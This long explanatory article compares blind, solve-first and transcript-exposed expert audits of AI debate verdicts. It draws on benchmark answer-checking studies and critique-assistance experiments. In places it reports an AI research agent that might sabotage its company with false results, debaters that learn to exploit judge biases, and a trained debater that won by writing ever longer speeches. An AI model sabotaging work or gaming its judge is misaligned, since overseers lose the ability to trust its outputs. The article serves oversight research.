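# Blind and transcript-exposed expert audits of AI debates

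## What is an expert audit of an AI debate, and what can the auditor be shown?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer for themselves. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks the winning answer, called the verdict. In an expert audit, someone who knows the subject later checks whether the verdicts in a sample of debates were correct. This gives an estimate of the verdict error rate, the share of debates in which the judge picked the wrong answer. The auditor can work out the answer without seeing the debate, or can read the debate first. Auditors make different mistakes in the two cases, so their estimates of the error rate can differ for the same verdicts.

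### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) defined the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

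Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion can change with every statement, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The transcript follows a single line of argument through a much larger tree of possible ones, so it leaves out considerations such as the beaches and the winter temperatures. It is useful only if two strong opponents steer it to the point that decides the question.

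Debate is meant for questions where ordinary checking fails. People can teach a model some tasks by demonstrating them. There are other tasks they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip, but they can still recognize success. For harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to notice. Irving and colleagues explain how debate could help with these by comparing it to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is good. But if two copies of the program play the game out from that position, the novice only has to count the score.

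They also give a mathematical example. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number, and splits her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that count in the same way, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does only some addition and that one test, instead of a count that no person could finish. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge need not solve the problem, only adjudicate between competing solutions. An expert auditor who ignores the transcript has to do the work that debate is meant to spare people.

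All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It can fail when a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can find in practice.

### Why verdicts need auditing

Judges get debates wrong fairly often. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, argued over hard comprehension questions about stories that the judges had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single arguer has no opponent. Lay judges did much worse in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,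 2026). After reading a debate between two AI models about a little-known development in science or technology, 57.6% of them chose the true statement. The team had balanced its sample so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, so the figure can't be used to estimate how accurate ordinary judges would be.

Style alone can change a judge's verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by padding them or filling them with jargon. Among 369 lay judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. That side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, so the shift can't be explained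 by that side being right more often. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one language model in a pre-test, and unselected speeches might have a smaller effect.

Such weaknesses matter more once verdicts serve as a training signal, because debaters can learn to exploit a judge's consistent errors, while random ones tend to average out over many rounds of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate before a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the debater playing the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won on almost every question, because the judge favoured length.

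The clearest account of what hangs on the error rate comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, say by producing false results. Debate training should make the agent honest, and the argument has four steps:

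1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction below a limit, ε.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate. Sabotage would take some number of bad actions, and an agent that errs so seldom is unlikely to commit that many before its environment resets.

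So somebody has to put a number on ε.

Human judges enter at the second step. Buhl and colleagues want to use debate because nobody can check the system's answers directly. They compare the debate with an ideal procedure, M, that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument and put every branch before a simulated human judge. Running M would take far too many resources, so a real debate serves as a practical substitute. M is only as good as the judgements that go into it, so the case needs human input with "bounded systematic error".

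They suggest gathering evidence from trial debates. In fields with known answers, such as mathematics, researchers could compare human judgement with the truth. They add that a good result there may not generalise to fields without known answers, and that it is hard to know how much systematic error is acceptable. In those other fields, they would at least check whether human judgement looks roughly reasonable or falls for known biases, but this would not test for unknown biases, of which there may be many. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, names limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error in human supervision.

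Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, stated the assumption more precisely: human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. (Here ε is the human error rate, whereas Buhl and colleagues use it for the error of the whole system.) Irving's proposed protocol lets the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the human answer on up to that fraction of questions, so a claim wins only if its argument holds no matter which of the answers, up to that fraction, are wrong. Someone must choose ε before the protocol can run.

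In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, asked how anyone would choose ε. Many of the questions that matter have no source of true answers to compare with the human ones, so Wei Dai did not see how an experiment could verify the bound. Irving replied that in some cases more resources can produce more accurate answers, for instance from teams with more expertise who take more time. If μ is also known, which Irving grants is hard, these answers give "some purchase on ε". Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option that Irving conceded "isn't amazing".

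Adjusting ε in this way sets it by what a developer can afford, without measuring anyone's error. Paying for better answers amounts to an expert audit. This meets Wei Dai's objection only where the experts are right and the judge is wrong, so the objection still holds for questions the experts can't answer correctly either.

Irving's post is also relevant to choosing which debates to audit. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, and most of those could be among the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little reassurance, so the auditor needs a sample of the debates that the trained debaters produce.

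### What the auditor sees

An organiser can show an auditor more or less of a case. There are four levels of exposure, ordered here from least to most.

1. **Question only.** The auditor has to produce an answer from scratch, and someone then matches it to the debaters' answers. This is usually the most laborious level. It is also the one most likely to reveal that both debaters were wrong.
2. **Question with candidate answers.** The auditor chooses between the answers that the debaters defended. Testing an answer is often easier than finding one, as with the root of an equation. With two options, though, a pure guess is right half the time.
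3. **Transcript without the verdict.** The auditor reads the arguments, with whatever calculations and quotations they contain, but does not learn who won.
4. **Transcript with the verdict.** The auditor also knows what the judge decided, and is now reviewing a decision as well as answering a question.

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge wrote comments between rounds and stated a probability for each answer. An unedited log of such a debate reveals the verdict, so an organiser who wanted to withhold it from the auditor would have to remove the judge's turns.

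Researchers have already tested judges under conditions much like these. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares judges who saw a question and two answers with judges who saw a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a sequence of conditions in which the judge first solves the task alone, then sees one proposed answer, then a one-sided defence of it, and finally a debate with a critic. The judges in both experiments were language models, so the results do not carry over to human experts, but the conditions would be easy to copy.

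In a blind audit, the expert answers the question without seeing the transcript or the verdict, but may see the candidate answers. In an exposed audit, the expert reads the transcript before deciding and may also know the verdict. In a solve-first audit, the expert records an answer blind, then reads the transcript and may revise the answer.

### One question, three audits

In an invented example, two debaters argue about a satellite that orbits the Earth low enough to meet a trace of air. One says it will speed up over the following weeks, and the other says it will slow down. The judge picks "slows down", which is wrong. Drag takes energy from the satellite, so it sinks into a lower orbit, where satellites move faster.

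In a blind audit, a physicist gets the question, perhaps the two answers, and a blank sheet. For a circular orbit of radius *r*, the energy is *E* = −*GMm*/2*r* and the speed is *v* = √(*GM*/*r*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Earth and *m* the mass of the satellite. Drag lowers *E*, so *r* must shrink and *v* must rise. The physicist records "speeds up", a confidence and the working. An organiser compares this answer with the judge's verdict, sees that they disagree, and counts the verdict as wrong. But a tired physicist might have relied on the intuition that friction slows things down. That answer would have matched the judge's, and the organiser would have counted the wrong verdict as correct. This error is a miss, and the opposite error, calling a correct verdict wrong, is a false alarm.

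In an exposed audit, the physicist reads the speeches before answering. The debater for "slows down" argues that drag pushes backwards while gravity pulls at right angles to a circular path, so nothing pushes the satellite forwards. The opponent replies that the path is not quite a circle. It spirals slightly inwards, so gravity pulls a little along the direction of travel, and that forward pull is twice as large as the drag. The physicist checks this step, finds that it holds, and records "speeds up" along with the speech that settled it. The debate may have corrected a physicist who would otherwise have answered wrongly. If the opponent had not thought of the spiral, the argument about right angles might have misled the physicist, because it is simple and true of an exact circle. In either case, the record contains only the answer given after reading, so it does not show what the physicist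 would have answered alone.

In a solve-first audit, the physicist writes "slows down" with 70% confidence, and the organiser locks that answer before releasing the transcript. After reading about the spiral, the physicist changes the answer to "speeds up" with 95% confidence and notes why. A change from a right answer to a wrong one would also leave two answers and a reason, so the organiser needs to decide in advance which answer counts towards the verdict error rate.

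### Experiments with an answer key

Debate experiments seldom face this choice, because their designers pick questions whose answers they already know. Michael and colleagues used questions about stories, with answers that readers with unlimited time had agreed on. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues scored their judges against dataset labels, and say that these fixed labels replace the expert group in their design. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, checked human judges against factual ground truth on claims about COVID-19, and Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles that a program can mark. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used mathematics for the same reason, but point out that anyone who had such labels would train on them. They write that debate is most needed where labels are missing, for example in open-ended research. An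 auditor would be needed in those same cases.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants across five conditions, comes closest to a solve-first audit. Each participant chose a statement, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read the arguments and chose again. In the plain debate condition, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after it. However, the participants were laypeople acting as judges, and the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves without having experts verify them. Michael and colleagues also recorded their judges' opinions before the first speech, but the debates were about fictional stories that the judges had not read. In 91% of debates the opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%, so the judges had hardly any blind answer to revise.

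No published study appears to have randomly assigned expert auditors to blind or transcript-exposed audits of debate verdicts. Most of the evidence for choosing between them comes from medicine, benchmark answer checking and decisions people make with AI advice. How well that evidence applies to debate audits depends on who the readers were and what they read.

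## How reliable is an expert who solves the question alone?

A blind auditor must decide what the question means, look up or derive any missing information, and give an answer. If that answer differs from the verdict, the judge may be wrong, the auditor may be wrong, or the question may have no single right answer, and the organiser can't tell which from the mismatch alone. A blind audit therefore depends on how accurately experts working alone can answer questions hard enough to need a debate.

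The closest evidence comes from experts who checked the answers in several of the hardest benchmarks, the sets of questions with fixed answers used to test AI models. Their task was roughly an auditor's, except that they checked an answer from the question's writer instead of a judge. Blind auditors should make the same kinds of mistakes on similarly difficult questions, but the share of bad answers these experts found should not carry over, because it depends on how carefully each benchmark's writers worked.

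### How a blind answer goes wrong

Experts sometimes give wrong answers out of carelessness. For GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, experts answered one another's questions. One expert who got a quantum computing question wrong later admitted to a careless mistake, and said that a solver's first impulse is to start calculating, although one could find the answer by eliminating options. The question was also faulty, because it asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, and these operators describe a process that changes states. A second expert pointed this out, while the first had understood what the writer meant. Experts can therefore agree on the answer to a question that is technically wrong.

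An auditor can also misread the task. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. Some of its multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options. A few outside reviewers didn't realise this and looked for published support for an open-ended answer. A debate auditor could make the same mistake by rejecting both candidate answers as inexact when the debaters were arguing over which was closer.

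Gaps in specialist knowledge are harder to guard against, because the auditor may not notice them. When several experts reviewed the same questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one sometimes confirmed the official answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Any of the others, working alone, might have called a correct answer wrong.

Some questions have two defensible readings. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam by researchers at Alibaba, describes one about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a word if the same model plays both parts. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The team changed it to exactly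 1, because the rule accepts a word with probability min(1, *P*<sub>target</sub>/*P*<sub>draft</sub>) and identical models give equal probabilities. An engineer who has watched such a system run might well give the original answer and a theorist the corrected one, and neither would be making a mistake.

An expert can reach the right answer for a wrong reason. The written solutions in Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this is common even among people who set questions in their own field. Zhai and colleagues looked at the chemistry questions that had failed their first round of checks. They judged 67.3% of the answers valid but 70.3% of the solutions invalid, so more than a third of these questions must have combined a valid answer with an invalid solution. Some of the defects were only missing steps or bad notation. Still, an organiser who compares only final answers would credit all of these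 writers with solving the problem. In a debate with two candidate answers, a guess is right half the time, so the organiser has good reason to collect the auditor's working as well.

### What agreement measured in GPQA

GPQA tries to estimate how many of its questions were sound. As in any blind audit, an expert's disagreement with the question writer could mean that the question was flawed or that the expert had made a mistake. Across all the questions collected, before filtering, experts matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. The researchers then read every response and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had stated or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement adds about 9 percentage points, which raises the figure to about 74%.

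The 65% and 74% figures measure how often experts agreed with the official answers, not how many of those answers are correct. Agreement would be 65% if every question were sound and experts failed on 35% of them, but also if experts never failed and 35% of the questions were broken.

The adjusted figure narrows this range only a little. It removes the mistakes that experts recognised and described but not those they never noticed, so the true share of sound questions could be higher than 74%. It could also be lower, since an expert may have matched a wrong official answer by luck or by sharing the writer's misconception. The adjustment also isn't purely blind, because experts have usually learned the official answer by the time they admit a mistake, and a few may have accepted that answer too easily.

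GPQA Diamond, the version of GPQA that most developers report, keeps a question only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. One of GPQA's makers estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. They guessed that experts seldom agreed with a writer for the wrong reason, but had not measured how often this happened. The only way they could think of to measure it was to have the writers and experts discuss each question together.

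The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Suppose each debate offers two answers and blind auditors agree with 65% of the verdicts. If the auditors beat chance and err independently of the judge, the verdict error rate could be anything from zero to 35%. An organiser can correct for the auditors' mistakes only after finding out how often they make them.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several audits of Humanity's Last Exam have used different methods. A question entered the exam only after leading AI models had failed to give its official answer. This filter favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is counted as failing. Human reviewers then checked the questions, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The error rates below are therefore probably higher than they would be for expert-written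 questions that had not been filtered this way.

The best-known figure comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. It concluded that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. FutureHouse's experts read the official answer and its rationale and looked for evidence on both, so they were not solving the questions blind.

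One question was how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampoules, which staff should use immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The rationale cited that standard, so the reviewers knew where to look. A blind auditor would have had to find it first, and might have been misled by a slide deck that seems to support the one-hour answer.

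For their own audits before release, the makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They fixed or removed questions with faults similar to those the students had found, then repeated the exercise on another 200. Organisers, question writers and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed, and the makers' final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. The students' work was close to a blind audit, but the published figure also reflects the later discussion, in which the writers could defend their answers.

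After FutureHouse published its result, the benchmark's makers reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported about 18% disagreement. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* does not state whether these reviewers solved the questions before they saw the answers.

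The two audits differed not only in what the reviewers saw but also in who they were, how many looked at each question, and whether the writer could reply, so the gap between 29% and 18% can't be attributed to what they saw. The difference between 18% and 25% is more informative because it comes from one set of reviews counted in two ways. More than a quarter of the questions that at least one expert rejected were accepted once the other experts' reviews were counted. Some of the lone dissenters had presumably missed something, though a dissenter may also have been the only one to see the flaw. The organiser of an audit with several experts has to fix the rule for combining their verdicts before seeing any results.

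Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its rationale, so they were exposed to the official solution. The only blind part was done by AI models, which made eight fresh attempts at each problem, and the team compared their answers with the official one. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and internal experts decided on the final versions, which gave 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the team lacked.

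Many of those revisions dealt with notation or the written solution, so the numbers don't mean that almost half of the official answers were wrong. But experts often fail to reach any conclusion. Among the questions that failed the first round, the team could not settle roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. In mathematics it could usually decide, and it judged 36.8% of the answers invalid. An audit form that allows only "right" or "wrong" would force experts to guess when they can't settle an answer.

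As evidence for the corrections, Zhai and colleagues report that models did far better on questions after their wording or answer was changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14% to 52%. This evidence isn't fully independent, because AI models also helped identify and repair the faulty questions. A mistake that models tend to share could have entered the new answers and raised the models' scores.

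Expert review can miss a great deal in mathematics too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, another benchmark. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, reports on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition that followed in June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems, repairing 135 and removing 12.

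### What a second blind expert adds

A second expert who works independently helps the organiser spot errors, because when the two disagree, at least one is wrong. Suppose each expert is wrong on 20% of questions and a debate offers two candidate answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, they disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, and both are right on the remaining 64%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for one expert alone. The organiser can send the disagreements to a third expert or allow more time for them.

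Real errors are unlikely to be independent, even if the experts never speak to each other, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose nobody gets the easy half of the questions wrong, and each expert fails on 40% of the rest. The average error rate is still 20%, but both experts are wrong on 8% of all questions, twice as many as before, and they disagree on only 24%. An organiser who assumed independence would take this lower disagreement as a sign of skill and estimate each expert's error rate at about 14%.

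An expert working alone is less reliable when a question has an attractive wrong answer. For example, a satellite that loses height to air drag speeds up. If 70% of tired physicists would write "slows down", two of them working blind would agree on the wrong answer 49% of the time and on the right one only 9% of the time. Adding more physicists of the same kind would make the majority more likely to be wrong. The judge may well have made the same mistake, and the audit would then appear to give strong independent support to a wrong verdict.

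Experts in one field learn from the same textbooks and pick up the same shortcuts, so they can make the same mistakes even when they are kept apart during an audit. Choosing experts with different backgrounds, such as an engineer and a theorist for the speculative decoding question, helps more. Comparing their working is also useful, because two auditors who reach the same answer by different routes are less likely to share a mistake than two who rely on the same untested assumption.

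### When the debaters know more than the auditor

So far the auditor has been at least as capable as the people whose answers were under review, but may no longer be as capable as AI debaters. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, with two other models within a percentage point. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the old way of designing benchmarks, which relied partly on human experts doing better than the models, as obsolete.

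These scores don't measure the gap between models and experts directly, because the experts' 65% covers every question collected for GPQA, while Diamond contains only questions on which experts did well. The scores still make it plausible that a strong debater would beat a lone expert on short questions like these, at least outside the expert's speciality. Models have also begun to answer questions that experts had left open. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics during pre-release testing.

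If debaters know more than the auditor, and the judge learns what they know from the debate, most disagreements in a blind audit will be due to the auditor's mistakes. Suppose 95% of verdicts are right and the auditor is independently right 80% of the time. Out of 100 debates, the auditor would wrongly reject 19 good verdicts and correctly reject 4 bad ones. Even a conscientious expert's objection would then be weak evidence against a particular verdict.

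Some of this disadvantage comes from missing facts. Humanity's Last Exam deliberately includes questions that its contributors drew from their own experiments, and outside reviewers often can't confirm the answers from published literature. An auditor could have the same difficulty if a debater has run an experiment or read a document that the auditor has never seen. An organiser can partly fix this by giving a blind auditor the data and sources without the arguments. In the story debates that Michael and colleagues ran, for example, an auditor could read the story. It's harder to make up for a debater that reasons better. Extra time may help, but an expert can spend a week on a problem without finding the key idea.

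### When solving alone takes too long

Blind answers to short questions are fairly cheap. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, excluding its lead researcher's salary, and experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget allowed two hours per question: 30 minutes for writing it, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by people from other fields. At these rates, a blind expert answer costs about $25. Recruiting experts is harder than paying them, because people with deep expertise usually have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income.

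Expert answers cost much more as questions get harder. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. At GPQA's rate, an answer that took one expert two eight-hour days would cost $1,600.

The research tasks in the safety case sketch are longer still. Buhl and colleagues expect them to take 5 to 15 days of human labour at 2025 levels of productivity, excluding computing time for experiments. One example is deciding how a computer-using agent should cache its context (store what it has already read for later use). At $100 an hour, one blind attempt would cost $4,000 to $12,000. A sample of 200 verdicts, the size used for Humanity's Last Exam, would take 1,000 to 3,000 working days and cost $0.8 million to $2.4 million with one expert per question.

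A large AI company might be able to solve that with money, but such tasks also have no single correct answer to compare against. The agent in the sketch sends back something like a research paper. Two good engineers could spend two weeks on the caching problem and arrive at different designs that both work, so a blind auditor's design would be little help in judging whether the agent's results were false. The organiser could break the task into narrower questions, such as whether a particular measurement is correct, but it would be hard to choose the right ones without seeing the debate, because the debaters' job is to find the few points on which the whole answer depends.

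For some questions, no expert has an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open as of August 2026, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 3%. The proofs could be graded without known solutions because the models had to write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Most research questions can't be checked this way, so an expert who can't solve one alone has to start from what the debaters wrote.

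## What does an expert catch by reading the debate?

An expert who reads the transcript starts with two worked-out answers and each debater's objections to the other. The objections identify the disputed steps, so the expert may only have to check a step that a blind auditor would have to find. Reading the transcript can also reveal the expert's own mistakes, such as misreading the question. Because the transcript contains the reasoning behind each answer, an expert can notice when a correct verdict rests on a bad argument or when a question has no single right answer.

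### Checking a step instead of finding it

A physicist who audits the satellite debate can confirm in a few lines that gravity pulls a spiralling satellite forwards, but might never think of the spiral when working from scratch. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a similar case from programming in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. A program had to build a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. It rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge, a language model, retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. In the debate, a critic pointed out that the sum can't be smaller than 2*n* − 1. The sum is smallest when the tree is a root with *n* − 1 leaves, because the root's subtree then has *n* nodes and each leaf counts as one. With three nodes the smallest sum is 5, so a request for 3 is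 impossible, but the program would have accepted it. The judge derived the bound again, traced that case and rejected the program.

People also do better when they start from someone else's attempt. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 university graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks. Some people answered a question alone, some first saw two people's solutions, and some first saw the two solutions and two critiques of them.

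| Task | Alone | With two solutions | With solutions and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min | 58.1%, 17.0 min | 60.9%, 15.8 min |
| School mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6 min | 82.5%, 14.6 min | 90.6%, 15.5 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min | 78.7%, 13.9 min | 84.4%, 10.3 min |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0%, 16.7 min | 75.0%, 16.0 min | 79.7%, 15.0 min |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7%, 16.3 min | 84.4%, 15.5 min | 85.9%, 12.6 min |

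Part of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A majority vote among five people who had solved the question alone came within about 2 to 9 percentage points of the last column. But five blind experts cost five times as much as one, while a transcript from AI debaters costs very little. On harder mathematics questions, the same graduates were right 44% of the time alone and 69% of the time after reading two solutions by an AI model. The model itself was right 63% of the time, so the graduates did more than copy it. They were not experts, however, and an expert who already knows how to solve a question has less to gain from someone else's solution.

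There is similar evidence for language models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. For each model, the percentage of steps it classified correctly was higher than the percentage it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have made the two percentages equal, so the result shows that the models caught some of their errors, but not that they are reliable checkers.

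Checking is easy only if the reader can follow the steps. *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) describes 20 students who each read a correct AI solution to a physics problem. None of them accepted it on first reading. For 12, the obstacle was the mathematics, and a vector method the class hadn't used put off another. An expert could have the same trouble with an argument from a neighbouring speciality, and might reject a sound verdict because of it.

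### What an opponent's objections add

An objection narrows the expert's job from judging a whole answer to judging one complaint about it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI checking system that divides the work in the same way. One stage proposes errors in a solution, and another repeatedly tests whether each one is real. The system found errors in published papers that the papers' authors later confirmed.

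*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such objections help people. Paid labellers at OpenAI read a passage and a summary of some aspect of it, then wrote down every flaw they could find in the summary. Half of them also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. These labellers found about 50% more flaws than the others.

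To test whether assistance led to better criticisms and not just more of them, the team also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted ones. The writers also judged whether the other criticisms were valid, and the valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%). But assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. That matters in an audit, where a single false objection can make an expert reject a correct verdict. On ordinary model-written summaries, labellers criticised 78% of the summaries with help and 54% without. These labellers were not subject experts, and checking a summary against its source is easier than checking whether a research claim is true.

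Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise poor answers without being able to say what was wrong with them. An opponent's failure to criticise a step is therefore only weak evidence that the step is sound.

The readers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) were closer to experts. They were paid code reviewers with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, although they sometimes didn't know the software library involved. Other contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT, a critic model, caught many more of these bugs than the reviewers did alone. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than unassisted ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that a second reviewer preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time.

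Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people working alone, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. An auditor who reads the debate could similarly sort through the debaters' objections without looking for others.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Critiques can therefore help reviewers find problems that an earlier reader missed. But the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with, so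 the critiques probably account for only part of the gap.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with real experts. Forty-five scientists, each working in their own subfield, rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from AI models. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, the best AI reviewer scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but about a quarter of the issues they raised were not raised by any human reviewer. An expert auditor could therefore learn something from an AI opponent. However, the scientists only rated the criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading them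 would improve decisions about the papers.

Different AI reviewers also overlapped more in the issues they raised than different human reviewers did (21% versus 3%). Two debaters built from one model may likewise share blind spots.

AI reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A blind auditor may be more likely to notice such a gap, because working through the problem requires the missing information. An exposed auditor has to deliberately look for what neither debater mentioned.

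False alarms also remain common in some fields. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the models for their reasoning before their verdict improved their reviews more than any other change. These reviewers were models, but an audit form could easily require human experts to give their reasoning first too.

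### Finding the flaw or only rejecting the answer

An expert can reject a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to its actual flaw. An organiser can detect this only by knowing where the flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides long solutions to questions in fields including medicine, mathematics and programming, in which experts have marked the specific errors. A researcher can ask readers what is wrong with a solution and compare their answers with the marked error.

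Even experts often reject a flawed solution without identifying its flaw. In one expert baseline, they rejected 92% of flawed solutions but named the flaw in only 60%. In another, the figures were 58% and 34%. In both baselines, experts failed to identify the marked error in more than a third of their rejections. Some may have noticed another real problem or had a justified suspicion that they couldn't put into words. But a reader who distrusts every solution would also reject all the flawed ones, along with all the sound ones. Requiring auditors to name the faulty step gives the organiser something to check.

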